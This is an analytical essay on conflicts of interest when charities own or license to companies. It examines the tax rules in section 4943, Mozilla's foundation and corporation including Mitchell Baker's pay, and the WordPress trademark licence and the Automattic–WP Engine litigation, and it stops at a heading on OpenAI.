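Under section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation and its insiders may together hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if outsiders clearly control the company. If the founder owns 30% and runs the company, the foundation may hold no more than 2%. The foundation owes a yearly tax of 10% of the value of any excess, and a tax of 200% if it still hasn't sold the excess in time. A foundation that owned all of a $50 million company would be $40 million over the limit, so it would owe $4 million a year and eventually $80 million. A foundation has five years to sell donated shares, and the IRS can allow another five for an unusually large and complex gift.

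### The exception for Newman's Own

These rules were a problem for Newman's Own, the food company founded by the actor Paul Newman, because a private foundation owns it. In February 2018 Congress added section 4943(g), which lifts the tax on business holdings if the foundation and the company meet three sets of conditions.

**Full ownership.** The foundation must hold all of the company's voting stock throughout the year, and it must not have bought any of its interest in the company. In practice, this means someone gave or left the company to the foundation.

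The all-profits-to-charity rule requires the company to pay the foundation an amount equal to its net operating income within 120 days of the end of each year. The company may first deduct its expenses, taxes and "a reasonable reserve" for working capital and other business needs. A fast-growing company will want a large reserve, and the law doesn't define how large is reasonable. The Treasury had complained about this sort of wording in 1965.

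**Independent operation.** Three rules apply at all times during the year:

- No substantial contributor to the foundation, and no relative of one, may be a director, officer, manager, employee or contractor of the company.
- Most of the foundation's directors must be people who are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a substantial contributor.
- The company may not have an outstanding loan to a substantial contributor or a relative of one.

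Under the first rule, a donor's daughter may not take even a summer job in the factory, and the donor may not advise the company as a paid consultant. But the rule depends on who gave money, not on who founded the organization, so a scientist who set up a foundation with other people's donations could still run its company.

Read literally, the second rule counts the donor's relatives but not the donor, and it doesn't count ordinary employees of the company. A donor could therefore chair the foundation and, with the other directors, choose who runs the company. On a board of five, the donor and two relatives could form a majority.

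The exception also leaves in place section 4941, which bans deals between a foundation and its donor's other companies. The Hughes case shows why that ban is needed even when the company is separated from its donor. Hughes Aircraft could have sent all its profit to the institute, under managers who had never met Hughes, and the institute could still have passed the money on to Hughes Tool through leases and debt payments.

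### Removing the founder or managing each vote

Founders who recuse themselves stay in both organisations and step out when a conflict arises. Section 4943(g) instead requires a founder who is a large donor to give up any post at the company. If the foundation in the licence example were a private one that had received the whole company as a gift from its founder, the federal test for disinterested approval would require the founder and the two employees to withdraw from the vote on the licence. Under section 4943(g), all five board members could keep their seats at the foundation and vote, provided that no more than two of them were directors or officers of the company, but the founder would have to leave the company.

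Removal is easier to check than recusal. An outsider needs a list of directors, staff and contractors and a list of large donors and their relatives, whereas checking a recusal means knowing what was on the agenda, who spoke and who left the room. Removal also covers decisions that never reach a vote, such as a manager's choice of supplier. But it misses conflicts that don't come from a job or a family tie. A foundation director who has invested in the company's main competitor passes the test in section 4943(g), but would have to step out under an ordinary recusal policy.

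Breaching the separation rule also costs more than a founder's failure to recuse from a vote, which puts only that deal in doubt. If a donor's relative works at the company for part of a year, the foundation can lose the exception for the whole year. For the $50 million company, that would in principle mean a $4 million tax.

The main drawback of separation is that the company loses the founder's knowledge. Newman's Own didn't face this problem when Congress passed the exception, because Newman had died in 2008. Hughes Aircraft may even have gained from its founder's absence. Two of its leading scientists quit in 1953 over how Hughes ran the business. After that he left decisions to an appointed manager, and by 1982 the company had 64,300 employees and $4.4 billion in sales. But it was already an established contractor with many other scientists when he stepped back. A young AI company whose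 founder leads the research would have more to lose. The founder could still advise from the foundation's board, but couldn't direct the work.

Separation also gives founders who want to keep running a company a reason to wait until retirement or death to give it away. They can instead split the ownership, as Patagonia did. According to Eldar and Orberg, one nonprofit receives Patagonia's profits, while a separate trust holds the votes and manages the company.

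Outside investors can't hold voting stock, and non-voting stock would be worth little to them because an amount equal to the company's profit must go to the foundation each year. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing power could hardly raise it by selling stock on these terms.

### Organisations outside these rules

The Hughes institute escaped the 1969 limits, even though it had helped to inspire them. In The Scientist's 1987 interview *Donald Fredrickson*, its president said, "We're not a private foundation". The IRS treats it as a medical research organisation, which must spend at least 3.5% of its endowment on research every year. While the institute owned Hughes Aircraft, nobody knew what the endowment was worth. At the price General Motors paid for the company, 3.5% would have been about $182 million a year, more than three times what the institute spent in 1983.

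Most public charities are also exempt from both sections, as are universities and hospitals. Eldar and Orberg point out that these nonprofits can control a business with few safeguards against outside investors, and OpenAI is their main example. Section 4958 still taxes insiders who get too good a deal from a public charity, but it doesn't limit how much of a company the charity can own or who can work there.

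Even a private foundation may own all of a business that is closely related to its charitable work, because section 4943 doesn't count a "functionally related business". A foundation for AI safety might argue that a company testing AI models for dangerous behaviour qualifies, but it would have a harder time with a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot. Section 4943 also doesn't apply to a foundation that licenses a trademark or software to a company but owns no part of it, though section 4941 may still forbid the licence if the foundation is private. The founder of a public charity can sit on its board and run the company that holds the licence.

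## Mozilla: a foundation that owns its company and licenses it the brand

Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla open-source software project, chaired the Mozilla Foundation while working for the Mozilla Corporation, the company that makes the Firefox browser. The Foundation owned all of the company and licensed the brand to it for a royalty. Baker held no shares, so a lower royalty would not have made her richer. But the company paid her as much as $6.9 million a year, and she influenced how it split money between the Foundation's public work and its own products. She stepped down as the company's chief executive in 2024 and left both boards in 2025. Since 2026 a new nonprofit, Mozilla.org, has owned the company and the brand.

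### A company that pays its owner for its name

The Foundation dates from 2003. In 2005 it announced the Corporation, a wholly owned, taxable subsidiary that would distribute Firefox and the email program Thunderbird (Mozilla Foundation, 2005). A sister company, MZLA, now makes Thunderbird. The Foundation files its tax returns as a public charity, so it didn't need an exception like the one Congress made for Newman's Own.

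Search engines, mainly Google, provide most of the company's revenue by paying to be offered in the browser. Mozilla's *Summary Portfolio Strategy* (2025) puts their share at about 85% of revenue and all other revenue at about $90 million a year, which implies a total of roughly $600 million. It puts the royalties and dividends that the companies return to their nonprofit parent in 2025 at $24 million, or about 4% of revenue. This is a smaller share than the 8% royalty in the licence example, but Mozilla's nonprofit parent also owns whatever profit stays in the companies.

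The Foundation depends heavily on this income. Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), its tax return for 2021, shows $20.0 million in licensing royalties, which was 65% of its revenue and about twice what it received in donations. The audited accounts are less helpful here because, as The Libre News notes, they present the Foundation and its subsidiaries as a single entity, and in such accounts a payment from a subsidiary to its parent cancels out.

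Mozilla also had a dispute with the IRS, eventually settled, over how to treat its income from search. A charity can usually receive royalties tax-free but owes tax on income from a business unrelated to its mission. The company now receives the search money and pays tax on its profit like any other business.

In a structure like Mozilla's, the tax authorities may care more about the royalty rate than the founder does, because a wholly owned company could deduct a huge royalty from its profit and pass the money to its parent without either owing tax. Federal law therefore generally taxes royalties from a subsidiary that a charity controls, though it exempts fair-priced royalties under some older contracts. In 2021 the Foundation reported $1.6 million of its royalties as unrelated business income and treated the other $18.4 million as untaxed.

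### What a founder without shares can still gain

In the licence example, the founder gained $300,000 a year from each percentage point taken off the royalty. At Mozilla, one percentage point of revenue is about $6 million a year, and Baker had no share of it. If the royalty were a point lower, the company's management would spend that $6 million on engineers and products, instead of the Foundation spending it on fellowships and campaigns. That sum is more than the $5.2 million the Foundation spent in 2021 on what it calls movement building, such as its guide to how well consumer products protect privacy.

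An executive may honestly think the engineers will do more for the mission. But running a bigger company also brings prestige and usually higher pay.

A founder's conflict of interest over pay is sharper in one respect when a charity owns the whole company. If the founder owned 30% of the company, an extra $1 million in salary would be worth only $700,000 to them before tax, because they would bear 30% of the cost. With no shares, they gain the full $1 million before tax, and the charity bears the cost.

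The company also had no outside shareholder to object. Its only shareholder was the Foundation, which Baker chaired. A company's board normally sets its chief executive's pay, and the shareholders choose the board. Even if Baker left the room whenever either board discussed her pay, the company's directors owed their seats to a board that she led. Those seats paid far more than seats on the Foundation's board. According to Mozilla's *Building a team to fix the internet*, the company paid its directors $200,000 a year, while the Foundation paid $25,000 plus a little more for committee work. The Foundation's tax return for 2024 shows somewhat higher fees for its own directors, from about $37,000 to $79,000.

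The Foundation's board had enough directors to act without Baker, even under California's strict voting rule. Its return for 2021 lists eight voting directors, six of them independent. The other two were evidently Baker and Mark Surman, the Foundation's executive director, since nobody else on the board drew a salary.

### Baker's pay

Baker joined the Foundation's board in 2003 as its first president and became the Corporation's first chief executive in 2005. She gave up that job in 2008 but stayed on both boards, and she ran the company again from 2020 to 2024. She held roles in both organisations for almost twenty years. In 2021 she worked one hour a week for the Foundation and 40 for the company, and only the company paid her.

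The figures are public because a charity must report what related companies pay its directors. The table draws on ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*, a collection of the Foundation's tax returns. The last column shows the Foundation's income from its programs, of which brand royalties made up 99% in 2021.

| Year | Baker's pay from the company | Foundation's program income |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.0 million | $6.3 million |
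| 2016 | $1.1 million | $8.5 million |
| 2018 | $2.5 million | $13.1 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $16.5 million |
| 2022 | $6.9 million | $19.8 million |
| 2024 | $6.1 million | $23.9 million |

Critics base their case on the rise in Baker's pay after 2020. It more than doubled in two years while Firefox was losing users, and by mid-2025 the browser had about 145 million monthly users. In 2022 she earned 20 times as much as Surman. In late 2024 the Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division. Baker's pay that year was more than half of what the Foundation spent on salaries for all staff below executive level.

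The figure for 2024 also puzzled people because Baker had stopped being chief executive in February. BohwaZ, a critic posting on social media, thought it was "either an error or a very nice salary". The total may include a bonus for 2023, because the form reports pay in the year when the employee receives it. Baker also remained chair for the rest of 2024, which may explain part of the figure.

Mozilla defends its executive pay on the grounds that it competes for staff with the largest technology companies. Those companies offer shares, while a company owned by a nonprofit can reward performance only in cash. To set executive pay, the Corporation combines pay data from mid-sized technology companies, weighted at 70%, with data from nonprofits, weighted at 30%. It aims for the 75th percentile of the combined data, which it says is about the 60th percentile for the technology industry. The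 Foundation aims for the same percentile but reverses the weights.

The choice of weights greatly affects the salary. Suppose the going rate for a chief executive is $7 million at a technology company and $500,000 at a nonprofit. If each formula were a weighted average of these rates, the Corporation's would give about $5 million and the Foundation's about $2.5 million. Deciding that the job belongs with technology companies is enough to reach the higher figure, even if nobody inflates a salary. Mozilla's explanation doesn't name the people who made that decision or who approved Baker's pay each year.

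Federal limits on excess benefits apply to this pay, even though the company paid it, because the Foundation controls the company. The limits depend on what similar organisations pay for similar work, so a chief executive who loses users may be a poor choice without being overpaid in the legal sense. The published figures do not prove that Baker was overpaid.

In Baker's favour, the table also shows that the Foundation's program income nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2024, so the charity was receiving much more from its companies even as the browser declined. But her pay grew faster, about sixfold.

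Mozilla's defence of the cash-only rule omits a drawback. Shares lose value when a company does badly, whereas cash already paid does not, so giving Baker shares would have tied her pay more closely to the company's results. But it would also have given her a personal interest in the company paying the foundation a low royalty, which the foundation's full ownership had removed.

Firefox's desktop share has since recovered somewhat, from 4.26% in November 2025 to 5.64% a year later, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*. It is hard to know how much credit Baker's successors deserve, since a browser's market share depends on its rivals and on decisions made years before.

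### The browser, the mission and other products

A second complaint about Baker's leadership was that the company spent money on side projects while its browser lost ground. In Mozilla's account of its plans, she said that when Mozilla began, the browser affected everything people did online, so a good browser gave Mozilla influence over the whole internet. She said this was no longer true, and she wanted the company to have several products and sources of revenue.

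There was also a financial argument, since a company that gets 85% of its revenue from search can't easily survive losing one large customer. MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) reports that Mozilla said it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" if it could no longer take Google's payments. Losing those payments would presumably reduce the Foundation's royalties too.

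The Corporation spent money on a social network, virtual reality, security products and the purchase of Fakespot, a shopping application, with poor results, at least at first. Mozilla acknowledges that this spending contributed to a substantial fall in operating earnings in 2023. In the first quarter of 2024, the company restructured and left social networking and virtual reality.

Recusal would have helped little with these decisions. A chief executive can't step out of every discussion of the product budget, because managing it is central to the job. The check has to come from the foundation, which as owner can replace the company's directors or demand a larger payment. At Mozilla, the executive whose strategy the foundation's board would have had to question also chaired that board. With a different chair, the board might have backed the same strategy, since the dependence on Google was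 real, but the public would have had more reason to trust its judgment.

### New boards and a new parent

Mozilla separated the two roles in stages. In February 2024 Laura Chambers, a board member, became the Corporation's interim chief executive, and Baker stayed on as chair to work on AI and internet safety. A year later Baker left both boards, and the Foundation and the Corporation each got its own chair.

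In June 2026, Mozilla.org became fully operational and took over the companies and trademarks that the Foundation had held. According to Mozilla, the new body decides how to divide capital among the organisations and pays the Foundation a yearly grant. The Foundation appoints most of the new body's directors. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* compares Mozilla.org to an endowment and explains that Mozilla, once a foundation and a browser company, now also includes an AI start-up, a data platform and a venture fund that need a common strategy. It does not give conflicts of interest as a reason for the change.

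Mozilla.org's nine directors now choose between grants and products. The Foundation's tax return for 2024 also lists five of them as Foundation directors, and at least one, Zain Habboo, still sits on both boards. This overlap gives the Foundation sympathetic directors on Mozilla.org's board when it sets the Foundation's grant. But the Foundation can't bargain very independently, because some of the people asking for the money may also be deciding on it.

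Mozilla.org judges the companies by what it calls a double bottom line of mission and money. By 2028 it wants every operating organisation to have at least one major AI product that advances Mozilla's published principles, and it wants royalties and dividends to grow by 10% a year. A numerical target for payments to the parent makes it harder for a company's managers to keep the money unnoticed. The AI target gives them a reason to keep more of it, since new products need investment, though Mozilla has $1.3 billion in reserves to draw on.

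Several executives now have overlapping roles, according to Mozilla's list of its leaders. Surman, now president of Mozilla.org, sits on the boards of the Foundation and the Corporation. Amy Keating, the chief operating officer, is a director of the venture fund, Mozilla Ventures, and of Mozilla Data Collective, which runs the data platform. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer, is on the board of Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools for developers. All three work for a management company that belongs to Mozilla.org, so they have less reason than Baker had to favour one company over the others. But they also meet monthly with the heads of the companies in a council that decides, among other things, how to allocate resources, and each of those heads could benefit from the outcome.

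Moves from the boards to paid jobs create a subtler problem. Mohamed Nanabhay left the Foundation's board in September 2022, shortly before the launch of Mozilla Ventures, which he now manages. Keating and Krikorian were also Foundation directors before they became executives. Former directors know the organisation well, and leaving the board first, as Nanabhay did, is better than holding both roles. But a director who hopes for an executive job has a reason not to annoy the people who might offer one, and disclosure forms do not cover that hope.

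Mozilla Ventures brings back ordinary conflicts of interest because it buys stakes in companies that Mozilla doesn't own, such as the AI company Hugging Face. Two of Mozilla.org's directors, Kerry Cooper and Nicole Wong, have roles at other investment firms. If one of those firms had money in a start-up that was seeking an investment from Mozilla, the director would need to disclose that interest and stay out of the decision. Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* shows that the Foundation publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

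Mozilla promises that its organisations will always remain under nonprofit ownership and control. It may find it harder to keep full ownership of some of the new companies than of the Corporation, because they don't have Google's payments to fund them. Mozilla Data Collective (2026), whose founder is also its chief executive, announced in September that it had raised $5 million. If a Mozilla company ever gives its founder shares, that founder will gain from a cheap licence to the Mozilla name in a way that Baker never could.

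## WordPress: a trademark given to a foundation and licensed back to the founder's company

WordPress is free software for building websites, and more than 40% of the web runs on it. Matt Mullenweg, who created it with Mike Little in 2003, is a director of the WordPress Foundation, the charity that owns the trademark. He also controls Automattic, a company that sells WordPress hosting. In 2010 Automattic gave the trademark to the foundation and, according to a competitor's lawsuit, took back the commercial rights the same day without paying for them. In 2024 Automattic relied on those rights to demand 8% of the competitor's revenue. The foundation owns no part of Automattic, so it had no claim to the money. Automattic's board put Mullenweg on leave in September 2026, but he was back in charge 33 hours later.

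### Three roles in one project

Mullenweg founded Automattic in 2005 to build businesses on the free WordPress software. The company owns the hosting service WordPress.com and WooCommerce, a tool that turns a WordPress site into an online shop. It has raised close to $1 billion from investors, who valued it at about $7.5 billion in 2021, as Roytburg reports in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (2026). Mullenweg founded the WordPress Foundation, a California public charity that exists to keep the software free for everyone, in 2006.

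He also owns wordpress.org, a separate website from the company's WordPress.com. WordPress sites fetch their updates and security fixes from wordpress.org, and it distributes more than 50,000 themes and plugins, which change how a site looks or what it can do.

WP Engine's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the most complete account of how these roles fit together. WP Engine competes with Automattic in WordPress hosting and is suing both Automattic and Mullenweg, so its account is partisan, and it has not been tested at trial. Mullenweg's own statements support some of it. For example, he has written that wordpress.org "belongs to me" and is not part of the foundation.

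| | Who holds it | Mullenweg's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Anyone may copy and change it under a free licence | Co-founder |
| Trademark | WordPress Foundation | Director since 2006 |
| Commercial rights to the trademark | Automattic | Chief executive and controlling shareholder |
| wordpress.org | Mullenweg himself | Owner |

Many people had assumed that the foundation owned the website. Its moderators, some of whom worked for Automattic or for Mullenweg's investment firm, told users that nobody owned it. According to WP Engine, Automattic's lawyer called the website a non-profit in an October 2024 post and then deleted the statement.

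The difference matters because charity law covers only what the foundation does. If the foundation owned the website, its directors would have to ask whether banning a company served the public, and Mullenweg would have to recuse himself if the company competed with his own. Because he owns the website privately, he can decide alone, subject to the ordinary law on contracts, competition and broken promises.

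### The gift and the licence-back

Automattic registered the WordPress trademark in 2006. Some volunteers who had helped write the software felt they had as much right to the name as the company did. On 9 September 2010 Mullenweg announced on his blog that Automattic had transferred the trademark to the foundation, and that the name was "now fully independent from any company". He added that companies don't often donate one of their most valuable assets "and give up control".

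His announcement didn't mention a licence. WP Engine alleges that on the same day he had the foundation grant one to Automattic on these terms:

- **Exclusive:** nobody else may use the trademark for the purposes that the licence covers, normally not even the foundation.
- **Fully paid and royalty-free:** Automattic owes the foundation nothing further.
- **Perpetual and irrevocable:** the licence has no end date, and the foundation can't cancel it.
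- **Worldwide and sublicensable:** Automattic may let other companies use the trademark anywhere, and may charge them for it.

WP Engine cites a document in the US trademark office's public records for these terms, so they are easier to verify than its claims about motive. Mullenweg has also been open about Automattic's position since the dispute began, writing on X in September 2024 that "the commercial trademark has always belonged to Automattic". The claims that he arranged both halves of the deal himself and kept quiet about the licence to mislead people remain allegations.

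Whether the foundation lost anything depends on whether the gift and the licence were one deal or two. Suppose the whole trademark was worth $10 million in 2010, and the commercial rights made up $9 million of that. If there were two deals, Automattic gave the foundation the whole trademark, and the foundation then gave $9 million of its value back to its founder's company for free. If there was one deal, Automattic only ever offered the trademark without the commercial rights, so the foundation received a gift worth $1 million and gave up nothing.

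WP Engine stresses that the transfer and the licence happened on the same day, because this suggests that control never left Automattic. But the timing also makes it more likely that they were one deal. The trademark would then count as what the charity got in return for the licence, which would help Mullenweg against a charge of self-dealing.

His announcement is harder to defend, because a company that keeps the exclusive commercial rights to a name has not given up control of it. Volunteers and competitors who believed the company had given up control may have put work and money into WordPress for that reason. WP Engine says it invested hundreds of millions of dollars and would have acted differently if it had known.

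### What a disinterested board would have had to find

Mullenweg almost certainly had a material financial interest in the licence, so California's self-dealing law, section 5233, would have applied. Unless the attorney general or a court approved the licence, the foundation's other directors had to conclude that it was fair and for the foundation's own benefit, and that the foundation couldn't have got better terms with reasonable effort.

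They could have reached the first two conclusions fairly easily. The foundation had almost no money, and the deal gave it ownership of a famous name. Even without the commercial rights, it could object to uses of the name that the licence didn't cover.

They would have had to bargain to reach the third. Automattic wanted to calm worries about its control of the name, so the foundation's agreement was worth something to it. Independent directors could have asked for a right to end the licence if Automattic misused the trademark or if another company bought Automattic, and for a share of any fees Automattic collected from sublicences. That share might have seemed trivial in 2010, but it would have been worth a great deal in 2024 if WP Engine had agreed to pay.

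They would also have needed to decide who would supervise Automattic. Under US trademark law, an owner that lets others use its trademark must control the quality of what they sell under it, or it can lose the trademark. If the foundation left this to Mullenweg, he would be supervising his own company.

A board of three could have approved the licence, but with Mullenweg excluded, California's voting rule would have required both other directors to vote in favour. If either had a material stake in Automattic, the foundation would have needed a new director or the approval of the attorney general or a court.

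The foundation also had little money for independent advice. To gain the federal presumption of fairness, its directors would have needed an appraisal or data on comparable licences. But the foundation began 2011 with total assets of $14,071, according to the tax return that WP Engine cites. It could hardly have paid for a valuation and its own trademark lawyer unless Automattic covered the bill, and an adviser paid by Automattic would have had a reason to please the company.

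WP Engine claims that Mullenweg "caused" the foundation to grant the licence. The best rebuttal would be minutes showing that two disinterested directors studied the terms and approved them without him.

The deal is now very hard to challenge as self-dealing. The attorney general had ten years to sue over an unreported deal, and that period ended in 2020. Yet by WP Engine's account, most of the WordPress community learned of the licence only in 2024. The trademark office's record was public all along, but people who believed the foundation controlled the name had no reason to look for it.

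### What the foundation told the authorities

WP Engine alleges that the foundation told California it had no contracts with any company in which a director had a financial interest. That answer would be wrong for 2010, when the foundation granted the licence, but could be right for later years if the state's question covered only the year of the filing.

The foundation also disclosed very little to the federal tax authorities. For 2010 it filed the shortest version of Form 990, an electronic postcard that asks for almost no financial detail. The postcard is for charities whose gross receipts are normally $50,000 or less, and WP Engine argues that the donated trademark should have counted towards that limit. The 2011 return was fuller but listed only cash, savings and investments as assets at the start of the year. WP Engine says that the foundation's public returns, which cover 14 years,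 never mention the licence or any payment for it, and that Mullenweg signed the last seven.

According to WP Engine, the trademark can't be worth nothing on a tax return and tens of millions of dollars a year when Automattic wants to charge for it. The foundation's limited rights could partly explain the difference, because an owner that receives no royalty, can't use the trademark commercially and can't cancel the licence has little that anyone would buy. The name was probably also worth less in 2010 than in 2024. A low value in the foundation's accounts may therefore be defensible, but it also suggests that the foundation received little.

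If WP Engine describes it correctly, the answer to California's question is more serious because it doesn't depend on any valuation. Disclosure would also have helped Mullenweg, since notifying the attorney general would have shortened the time limit for a lawsuit.

Automattic denies wrongdoing and called the original complaint "meritless" and a "gross mischaracterization of reality", according to the blog post *The WordPress War*. When Automattic and Mullenweg asked the court to dismiss the case, Mullenweg argued that he had "no obligation to provide" WP Engine with access to wordpress.org (Roth, *WordPress cofounder asks court to dismiss WP Engine's lawsuit*, 2024). In response to the February 2026 complaint, Automattic said that WP Engine was trying to revive claims the court had already dismissed (TechRadar, *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*). Mullenweg's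 argument about access is strong if the website is his private property, but weaker if he encouraged people to think otherwise.

### An 8% fee for the founder's company

Automattic and WP Engine were once on good terms. Automattic invested in WP Engine in 2011 and remained an investor until 2018. In March 2023 Mullenweg spoke at WP Engine's developer conference and urged the audience to support companies like it. WP Engine's website already used the word "WordPress" much as it did when the dispute began, and Mullenweg later said he had known about this for years.

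In September 2024 Automattic demanded that WP Engine pay 8% of its revenue for a trademark licence, which WP Engine puts at tens of millions of dollars a year. Mullenweg wanted an answer before he gave a speech at a WordPress conference on 20 September, and he threatened a "scorched earth nuclear approach" if WP Engine refused. WP Engine didn't agree, so he attacked the company in the speech. Within days he blocked it from wordpress.org, which left its customers unable to update their plugins in the usual way. Automattic then took over a WP Engine plugin that ran on more than two million websites.

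Mullenweg needed more than one of his roles to do this. Automattic could ask for a fee because of its licence from the foundation, and he could punish a refusal because he owned the website.

Mullenweg argued that WP Engine made a lot of money from free software and gave too little back. WP Engine disputes this and says it has contributed tens of millions of dollars to the community. Mullenweg acknowledged in an interview that no law requires companies to give back. He said trademark law was "the law that we're using to try to encourage them".

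A foundation could reasonably take that view of a company whose business depended on its software. But it would then want the money spent on the software, or ask the company to assign programmers to work on it. Here the fee was to go to Automattic, which competes with WP Engine for customers. Automattic is the largest financial contributor to the WordPress project and might have passed some of the money on, but it would have decided how much.

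The amount had little to do with the name's value. According to WP Engine, Mullenweg said at a technology conference in October 2024 that he had chosen 8% because he thought WP Engine could afford it. By comparison, Mozilla's companies pay the nonprofit that owns them about 4% of their revenue in royalties and dividends combined.

In the invented licence example, the founder gains when the foundation charges too little, but at WordPress the founder can also gain when the foundation interprets its trademark too strictly. The foundation has a reason to let companies say freely that they host WordPress sites, because this spreads the software. But Automattic can sell sublicences, so it gains if more companies need one. According to TechRadar, WP Engine alleges that Mullenweg planned to demand similar royalties from ten other hosting companies.

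The foundation's trademark policy became part of the dispute. For years the policy had said that the trademark didn't cover the abbreviation "WP" and that people could use it "in any way you see fit". After WP Engine sent a legal warning to Automattic and Mullenweg, the foundation changed it to ask people not to use "WP" in a way that causes confusion. At the time, the founder's company wanted money from a business with "WP" in its name. The new wording is mild and could have been sensible at any other time, but a foundation that cared about appearances would have left the decision to directors with no stake in Automattic, or waited until the dispute was over.

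### The lawsuit since October 2024

WP Engine sued on 2 October 2024. Because it is an outsider to the foundation, it can't sue over self-dealing without the attorney general's permission. None of the 18 claims in its current complaint is for self-dealing. The claims include unfair competition, libel, broken promises, computer misuse, monopolization and interference with its contracts.

In December 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side from serious harm until the court decides the case. It required Automattic to stop blocking WP Engine from wordpress.org and to stop interfering with its plugins. WP Engine regained access about eleven weeks after Mullenweg had cut it off. Even a fully independent foundation board couldn't have restored that access, because the foundation didn't own the website.

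Automattic and Mullenweg asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss 18 of WP Engine's claims in whole or in part (*Order re Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge's September 2025 ruling let the claims of defamation, trade libel and unjust enrichment continue but dismissed those for monopolization and attempted extortion, according to Courthouse News' *WPEngine dodges most of dismissal bid in WordPress licensing fight* (2025). Post Status' *Matt Declares a Legal Win v. WP Engine* counts nine claims that went forward.

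The court dismissed WP Engine's extortion claim for good but allowed the company to rewrite its monopolization claims. Mullenweg was therefore only half right when he wrote on his blog that the court had "knocked out" the antitrust and extortion claims, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. The judge, quoted in PPC Land's *WordPress founders beat major lawsuit claims in federal court ruling*, dismissed the extortion claim because WP Engine couldn't show that California law lets a private company sue for attempted extortion. She didn't decide whether the threats had amounted to extortion. Three weeks later, WP Engine filed the rewritten monopolization claims in a new complaint that brought back six claims, according to Search Engine Journal's *WP Engine Vs Automattic & Mullenweg Is Back In Play*.

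In October 2025 Automattic countersued WP Engine for infringing the trademark and, in the words of Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*, sowing "confusion". WP Engine's *Ensuring Stability and Security* shows that Mullenweg, WooCommerce and the WordPress Foundation joined in these claims. The foundation had a legitimate reason to take part, because it owns the trademark and could lose rights it never defends. But it was also helping its founder's company against a competitor, and if the claims succeed, Automattic will be better placed to sell sublicences. Disinterested directors would have wanted separate legal advice on whether the foundation should sue, who would pay its costs if it lost, and what it would receive if it won.

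WP Engine filed its current complaint in February 2026, using documents that Automattic had to hand over. In one, dated a week before the speech, Mullenweg wrote that if things didn't "resolve well" with WP Engine, the result would look like "all-out nuclear war".

Other messages may be missing. *WordPress Judge Calls Deleted Message Claims 'Concerning'* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a magistrate judge said WP Engine "plausibly contends" that Mullenweg deleted relevant documents, or let others delete them, after he had a duty to keep them. WP Engine asked the court to punish Automattic by throwing out its trademark claims. At a hearing on 7 October, the judge leaned towards refusing. He called a post by Mullenweg about using disappearing messages "admittedly problematic" but couldn't see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence, according to *Judge Says He’s Leaning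 Toward Denying WP Engine’s Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026). But he criticized Automattic's previous lawyers for overstating their efforts to save the messages, according to Roytburg.

These messages matter so much partly because Mullenweg owns the website himself and could act without a meeting. When a board bans a competitor, its minutes usually record the reasons and who attended, but here the only record of the reasons may be on Mullenweg's phone.

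WP Engine's antitrust claims survived a second attempt to dismiss them on 24 September 2026, although Automattic won on seven other points (Montti, 2026, *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*). If WP Engine wins on those claims, it could collect three times its damages. The case was still unresolved in October.

Automattic has applied to run ".wordpress" as an internet domain ending like ".com", according to *Automattic Wants .wordpress. It Doesn’t Own WordPress* (2026). It is unclear whether the 2010 licence covers this. If it doesn't, the foundation would have to decide whether to consent and at what price, and this time it couldn't argue that it was merely accepting a gift. Mullenweg said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of Automattic's votes, according to *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* (Dina, 2026). That is far above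 the 35% threshold in federal tax law, so Automattic itself could owe the tax on any excess benefit.

### The board vote of September 2026

Automattic's board had four members in September 2026: Mullenweg, Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker. On 9 September the other three voted to put Mullenweg on paid leave, and he voted against. They made Mark Davies, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive, while Mullenweg remained a director. *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* (Cole, 2026) reports that he told staff he had received the resolution 50 minutes before the meeting, and that the others had refused him even a few hours to have an independent lawyer review it.

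Mullenweg was back in control 33 hours later. Of the three directors who had voted for his leave, Schneider and Decker resigned, and Mullenweg removed Dunwoody. Davies and the chief legal officer lost their jobs. Three days after the vote, when all three directors were gone, a spokesperson said that Mullenweg was chairman and chief executive "with full support of the board", as Dina reported in *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (2026).

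Neither Mullenweg nor the former directors have explained the vote or how he reversed it. A person familiar with the investment firm BlackRock's stake in Automattic told Roytburg that they didn't understand how Mullenweg had reinstated himself. He probably used his 84% of the votes. Automattic is a Delaware company, and in Delaware whoever holds most of the votes can usually replace the directors at any time. Sam Altman also returned to OpenAI within days of his removal in 2023, but he had no such voting power.

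Roytburg connects the episode to a long internal disagreement over the fight with WP Engine. In 2024 Mullenweg offered employees who disagreed with him at least $30,000 to leave, and 159 accepted. The directors may have had the lawsuit in mind, but they may also have had unrelated reasons.

Three of the four directors opposed the founder, so they could pass a resolution but not enforce it. Howard Hughes's executive committee had the same weakness because Hughes could dismiss its members. An outside director at a company like Automattic can refuse to approve a deal, and that refusal can matter in court, but the founder can then replace that director.

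In late September Mullenweg announced four new directors: the novelist Hugh Howey, the self-help author Amy Chan, and two founders of IRL, a social app that closed in 2023 after investigations found that nearly all its users were bots. The new directors know what happened to those who voted against Mullenweg, although being chosen by him doesn't in itself give them a legal conflict of interest.

Mullenweg would still have had a conflict of interest if the leave had lasted. He would have lost his job at Automattic for a time but kept his shares, and so a financial interest in the terms of the foundation's licence. He would also have kept his seat on the foundation's board and his ownership of wordpress.org. Automattic distributes its own plugins through that website, so an interim chief executive would have had to rely on Mullenweg's goodwill, much as WP Engine did before September 2024.

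## OpenAI from 2019 to 2023: a voting rule that missed the founder's other interests

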